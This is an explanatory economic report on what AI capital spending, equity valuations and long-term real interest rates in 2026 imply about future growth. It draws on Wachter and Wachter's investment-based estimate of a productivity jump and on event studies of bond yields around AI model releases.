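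For a larger leap, in which total consumption rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves, a yearly chance of 0.5 percent is enough to make the price of AI shares infinite in the model. The cause is much the same as in the constant-growth formula, because the model allows such leaps to repeat forever. If the leap could happen only once, the same equations would give an extreme but finite price of about 160 times dividends. Government policy could lower the price further. In one of Chen's examples, the state taxes 30 percent of the AI owners' consumption after the leap and gives the money to the household. Even if more than a quarter of that money were wasted, the household would have 3.5 times as much to spend as before and would have much less need for insurance.

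### Whether the theory or the shortcut fails

The formulas fail in these cases because they assume that one growth rate and one discount rate will last forever. The cases don't refute the underlying idea that a share is worth its future payments, discounted for time and risk. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) applies that idea to AI companies and concludes that fast growth can justify high prices if the growth is likely, lasts long enough and is discounted properly.

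Simpler measures have the same problem. A price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by yearly profit per share, also depends on future growth and the discount rate, though neither appears in it. In September 2026, O'Mahony reported in *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble* that profits at American technology companies had grown so fast that their valuations had fallen even as the market rose. If prices rise by 30 percent and profits by 50 percent, a ratio of 30 falls to 26. The shares look cheaper, but they are cheaper only if the profits last. Haver Analytics likewise warns that investors are paying high multiples of profits that already reflect historically wide margins. If a company trades at 25 times earnings with a 15 percent profit margin, a fall in the margin to 10 percent would raise the ratio to 37.5, assuming the share price and sales stay the same.

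Discounted cash flow at least makes analysts state their assumptions, but a precise result can still give false confidence. Suppose a share will pay a $1 dividend next year, and an analyst thinks long-run dividend growth is equally likely to be 3 or 7 percent. If the analyst uses the average of 5 percent and a discount rate of 8 percent, the share appears to be worth $33. But the two possible values are $20 and $100, which average $60. If the analyst adds even a one-in-a-million chance that growth stays at 8 percent forever, the average becomes infinite. To get a usable answer, the analyst has to estimate how long very fast growth could last and how far discount rates would rise with it, and there is no historical example to base either estimate on.

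## What AI investment and market prices imply about growth

There is no historical example of very fast growth, but companies and investors still act on their expectations of the future. When a company builds a data centre or an investor buys a 30-year bond, economists can estimate how much growth would justify that decision. The largest technology companies' spending makes sense if they expect the AI industry to become much more productive, but by itself it implies only about 5 percent of extra GDP by 2030. Long-term interest rates have also risen in 2026, though expectations of an AI boom seem to explain only a small part of the rise.

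### How spending reveals expectations

Suppose a company's investors require a 15 percent annual return, and its servers lose a quarter of their value each year. Every $100 of servers has to earn $40 a year, $15 for the investors and $25 to replace worn-out equipment. The company puts its first servers to the most valuable uses, so each further purchase earns less, and it stops buying when the next $100 would earn less than $40. If it later triples its stock of servers, it must think servers have become more useful, because otherwise the extra ones would earn less than $40 per $100.

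Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their June 2026 paper gives the five companies' combined capital expenditure.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

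Investment in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The percentages for AI are approximate because the companies spend some of the money outside the United States.

The 2026 forecast now looks slightly low. Lu (2026), in *The U.S. market has never been more focused on one single bet*, put this year's spending by the largest cloud companies at $800 billion. According to Kotlikoff (2026), in *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?*, Alphabet reported in late October that it had invested another $51 billion in AI in three months and planned to invest even more. Four such quarters would total $204 billion, more than the $180 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected Alphabet to spend in 2026. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027 when they wrote, so they estimated 2027 spending from contracts, leases and building plans.

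### A productivity jump of 2.7 times

Wachter and Wachter's model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in each sector is

output = *z*^(2/3) × *K*^(1/3)

where *K* is capital and *z* is productivity. Companies want capital in proportion to *z*, so if productivity doubles, they want twice as much equipment.

Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year. If that was just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out each year, they owned $620 billion of it. Now suppose productivity jumps to *J* times its old level. The companies replace the usual quarter in the first year and also expand their stock to *J* times its old size. They then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion in total, so

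620 × (0.25 + (*J* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *J*) = 2,452

which gives a *J* of about 2.7. The sector's TFP rises less, to about 1.9 times its old level, and the extra equipment raises output the rest of the way to 2.7 times.

In the model, the effect on the whole economy is modest because the AI sector produces only 3.1 percent of output before the boom. If the sector's output rises to 2.7 times its old level and nothing else changes, GDP rises by 3.1 percent × 1.7, or about 5 percent. That is between the modest and substantial scenarios in Anthropic's model.

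The enlarged stock of equipment, worth about $1.7 trillion, would have to earn about $670 billion a year to justify the spending. This is roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and AI companies could earn it in an economy that grows at an ordinary rate.

### Where the estimate of 58 percent comes from

The larger estimates depend on further jumps. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

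| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | GDP added by AI | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 20% | 2.6 points | 19% |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 58% | 6.8 points | 39% |

These gains assume that companies have had time to install all the equipment that each jump makes worthwhile. Growth does not keep accelerating in the third scenario, so the scenario is not a singularity in the economists' sense. Even with ordinary growth included, the economy would grow an average of only about 9 percent a year.

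AI leaders have predicted much more than this. Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or $52 trillion in total. Reaching that output would take about three further jumps, one more than their most extreme scenario includes. The spending up to 2027 is evidence for only the initial jump.

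For the years after 2030, they use share prices to estimate the yearly chance of a jump. The S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06 percent in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, the constant-growth formula implies that dividends will grow by about 7 percent a year. In the model, a 4 percent yearly chance of a jump produces that growth. The whole economy would also grow at this rate once the AI sector made up nearly all of it.

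This is the weakest step in the paper. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits. If buybacks brought the total yield to 2.5 percent, the same calculation would give growth of 5.5 percent. The index also includes banks, drug makers and other companies outside the AI sector.

### Effects on interest rates and required returns

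Wachter and Wachter also calculate how their scenarios would affect the safe real interest rate (the rate after inflation) and the equity premium. The table shows their results for a medium level of risk aversion.

| Situation after 2030 | Safe real interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Transformative | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Singularity | 4.2% | 1.0% |
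| AI sector is the whole economy | 4.2% | 3.5% |

The paper's main result, that the safe rate rises by half a point and the premium by 3 points, comes from the last row. In the moderate scenario, neither changes much. The premium rises because shares pay off most in a boom, when people are rich and need the money least. Expected growth raises the safe rate, but uncertainty about whether a boom will come makes people save more, which offsets part of the rise.

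The levels in the model are less realistic than the changes. Without a boom, the model's premium is only 0.4 percent, compared with the 5 percent assumed in the calculation from share prices. This is partly because the model values a claim on everything people consume, which is safer than a typical share.

### How far to trust the inference

Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method shows what managers believe, which may be wrong. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed, and the same calculation then would also have pointed to a productivity boom.

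Companies may also overinvest because they are racing each other. If five companies each expect to win most of the same market, their combined spending will be too high even if the market is as large as they think. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied jump ranged from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. So rivalry doesn't explain the spending unless the companies are also optimistic about AI. But if only one or two of them survive, much of the equipment will go to waste, and the gain in GDP will be smaller.

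Third, companies may be investing to protect the revenue they already have. Suppose a search company would lose $40 billion a year in advertising to a rival's chatbot unless it bought $100 billion of servers. The purchase would meet the 40 percent target even though the company's revenue would not grow. Total output might not rise either, but the spending would still count in the model as evidence of higher productivity.

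The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in 2026 that the AI boom could end in a "lengthy investment bust". Lu, who advises the investment firm KKR, reports KKR's finding that more than half of the investment in AI firms comes from other AI firms, and that the recipients use it to buy their backers' products. A chip maker can therefore report strong sales before the AI firms buying its chips have sold much AI to their own customers.

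The result also depends on spending that hasn't happened yet, since the estimate for 2027 makes up 44 percent of the total. If spending stayed at $755 billion that year, the implied jump would fall from 2.7 times to 2.4 times.

The baseline matters more, because the $155 billion for 2022 includes Amazon's warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI. If only half of it was for AI and the other half has continued unchanged, the jump becomes 4.4-fold. The moderate scenario still adds about 5 percent to GDP, because the sector starts half as large. But the other two scenarios assume that later jumps are as big as the first, so they would add about 28 and 130 percent instead of 20 and 58. The investment data therefore constrain the low estimate fairly well but barely constrain the high ones.

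Wachter and Wachter assume a 50 percent chance of each further jump because that figure represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether it happens. With this assumption, the average gain across the scenarios is 26 percent of GDP. If the chance were 10 percent, the average gain would be 8.5 percent, and the most extreme scenario would have a probability of 1 percent instead of 25 percent.

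The true jump could also be larger than 2.7 times, because cautious managers might invest less than they should, and a company with little competition might limit its investment to keep prices high. But if companies are already building for breakthroughs they expect after 2027, the first jump is smaller than the model's estimate.

### The test from long-term interest rates

Bond prices offer a different test, because they reflect what investors expect for the whole economy and not just for AI companies. Under standard theory, long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction. In a January 2023 online essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

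Chow and colleagues' later paper supports the link between growth and interest rates with data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real yields on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the data cover only a few decades, with many overlapping periods, and none of these countries has grown at close to 15 percent a year.

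The test is better at detecting a boom that investors widely expect than at ruling out one they consider possible but unlikely. In the earlier example, the real interest rate equals 1 percent plus expected growth. If investors normally expected 2 percent growth but were certain that the next 30 years would include a decade of 15 percent growth, the 30-year real yield would be about 7.2 percent. It would be 4.5 percent if they thought the boom had a one in two chance, and only 3.2 percent if they thought it had a one in ten chance. A yield near 3 percent is strong evidence that investors don't think such a boom is likely, but they could still give it a 10 percent chance.

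The link may also be weaker than the simple rule suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brings new goods, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people may want to save for them rather than borrow against future wealth. Higher growth would also make the US government's debt easier to repay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could lower the yield on its bonds by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which would hide much of the rise they predict.

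### Real interest rates in late 2026

Real rates are now high by recent standards. The 30-year real yield averaged 2.58 percent in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026). At an auction in August 2026 it was 2.97 percent, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The ten-year real yield was 2.91 percent on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

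This rise looks like what the theory predicts, particularly since most of the increase in ten-year yields between late February and September came from real yields rather than expected inflation (Chinn 2026, *Is It Real?*). However, real yields also rise when borrowers compete for a limited supply of savings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to 金融界. The US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion over the year. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson 2026) also links the rise to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments.

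In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (2026), the economist Robin Brooks argues from data on American saving and investment that the government deficit is almost entirely to blame for higher yields. If lenders were worried about government debt, we would expect a rise in the term premium, the extra return they want for holding long-term bonds. But in three models, higher expected short-term rates account for much of the 2026 increase in ten-year yields, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). That fits a strong economy or a stricter Federal Reserve better than it fits worry about debt, although the models give different estimates of how much the term premium contributed.

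Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of faster growth, and the rest mainly to inflation and government deficits (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026)). If the same fraction applies to the 30-year real yield, AI added less than 0.1 percentage points between December and August. By a rough calculation based on the earlier example, investors would need to expect only about a 3 percent chance of a decade of 15 percent growth to explain that increase.

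### Bond yields around the release of new models

Studying individual AI releases avoids some of these problems, because deficits and wars don't normally change on the day a company launches a model. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They compared the changes in yields with those around thousands of sets of random dates from the same years.

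Long-term yields fell around the AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers had early access to some models. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner, and showed no clear change around the other 13. The pattern held in a series of checks, but because there were so few releases, the evidence is weaker over the full six weeks than over the three weeks on either side of a release.

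Yields fell around the AI releases, although in the simple theory good news about AI should raise them. A standard model can explain the fall if each release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, the releases together could have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance, by 2.9 points. The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), proposed explanations of this kind. But it is hard to believe that ChatGPT and its successors persuaded investors to give up most of the growth they had expected.

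Andrews and Farboodi now also discuss explanations in which growth speeds up but yields fall. AI might enrich people who already save a large share of their income, and they would put some of the extra money into safe bonds. Or AI might hurt the workers and savers who hold those bonds, as in Caleb Maresca's model, described on Marginal Revolution, in which yields fall slightly for bonds of every maturity. Faster growth could also make government debt safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

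The study therefore suggests that investors see new models as news about the whole economy, but it doesn't show whether they expect faster growth. Even that conclusion may depend on which releases the study includes. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed, so the total effect of AI news on yields may be smaller than they estimated.

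### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq peaked on 6 October 2026 and had fallen 8 percent by the end of the month. Kotlikoff reports that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 13 percent over the same period. Alphabet lost 13 percent in two days after reporting its $51 billion of investment. AI shares sold off again in the first week of November.

Investors worried about the returns on AI spending, how companies would pay for it, and whether new rules would slow the construction of data centres. They could have all these worries without lowering their forecast of AI's eventual effect on the economy. Suppose investors expect AI to add $1 trillion a year to output and one company to keep $100 billion of it as profit. If a competitor's cheaper model cuts that profit to $70 billion, the company loses 30 percent of its value, but AI still adds the same amount to output and customers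 receive the difference. Faster growth can also lower share prices if it raises discount rates enough.

Bond prices fit this reading. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) found that the November sell-off had almost no effect on long-term yields. If investors had suddenly given up on an economy-wide boom, yields should have fallen. Brooks instead concludes that AI hadn't pushed yields up in the first place. Both could be true, but a single week is weak evidence for either, because other news can hide a small change.

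Railways show that a technology can succeed even when its investors are ruined. After the Panic of 1893, a third of American railways went bankrupt and more than 500 banks failed, according to Lu. Yet the track network grew from 164,000 miles in 1890 to 254,000 in 1916. Wachter and Wachter report that American output per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. That is only 1.7 percent a year, so railways were useful but did not produce explosive growth.

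A crash could nonetheless delay growth by cutting off the money for new data centres. The largest cloud companies increasingly borrow to build because their plans exceed their cash flow. AI-related companies issued 10 percent of new investment-grade bonds (those with a relatively low risk of default) in 2026, up from 2 percent in 2023, according to Lu. Many AI firms also depend on one another for money and sales, so trouble at one could spread. For example, OpenAI has ordered about $300 billion of data services from Oracle. Kotlikoff points out that if OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might be unable to pay the companies that build and own its data centres, and those companies might then default on their own loans.

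Neither high nor falling share prices settle whether fast growth is coming. Prices may be high because investors expect AI companies to take profits from other firms, want insurance against losing their own jobs to AI, or are too optimistic. If investors were confident that the whole economy would soon grow by 15 percent a year, they would be unlikely to lend to the US government for 30 years at a real return of about 3 percent.
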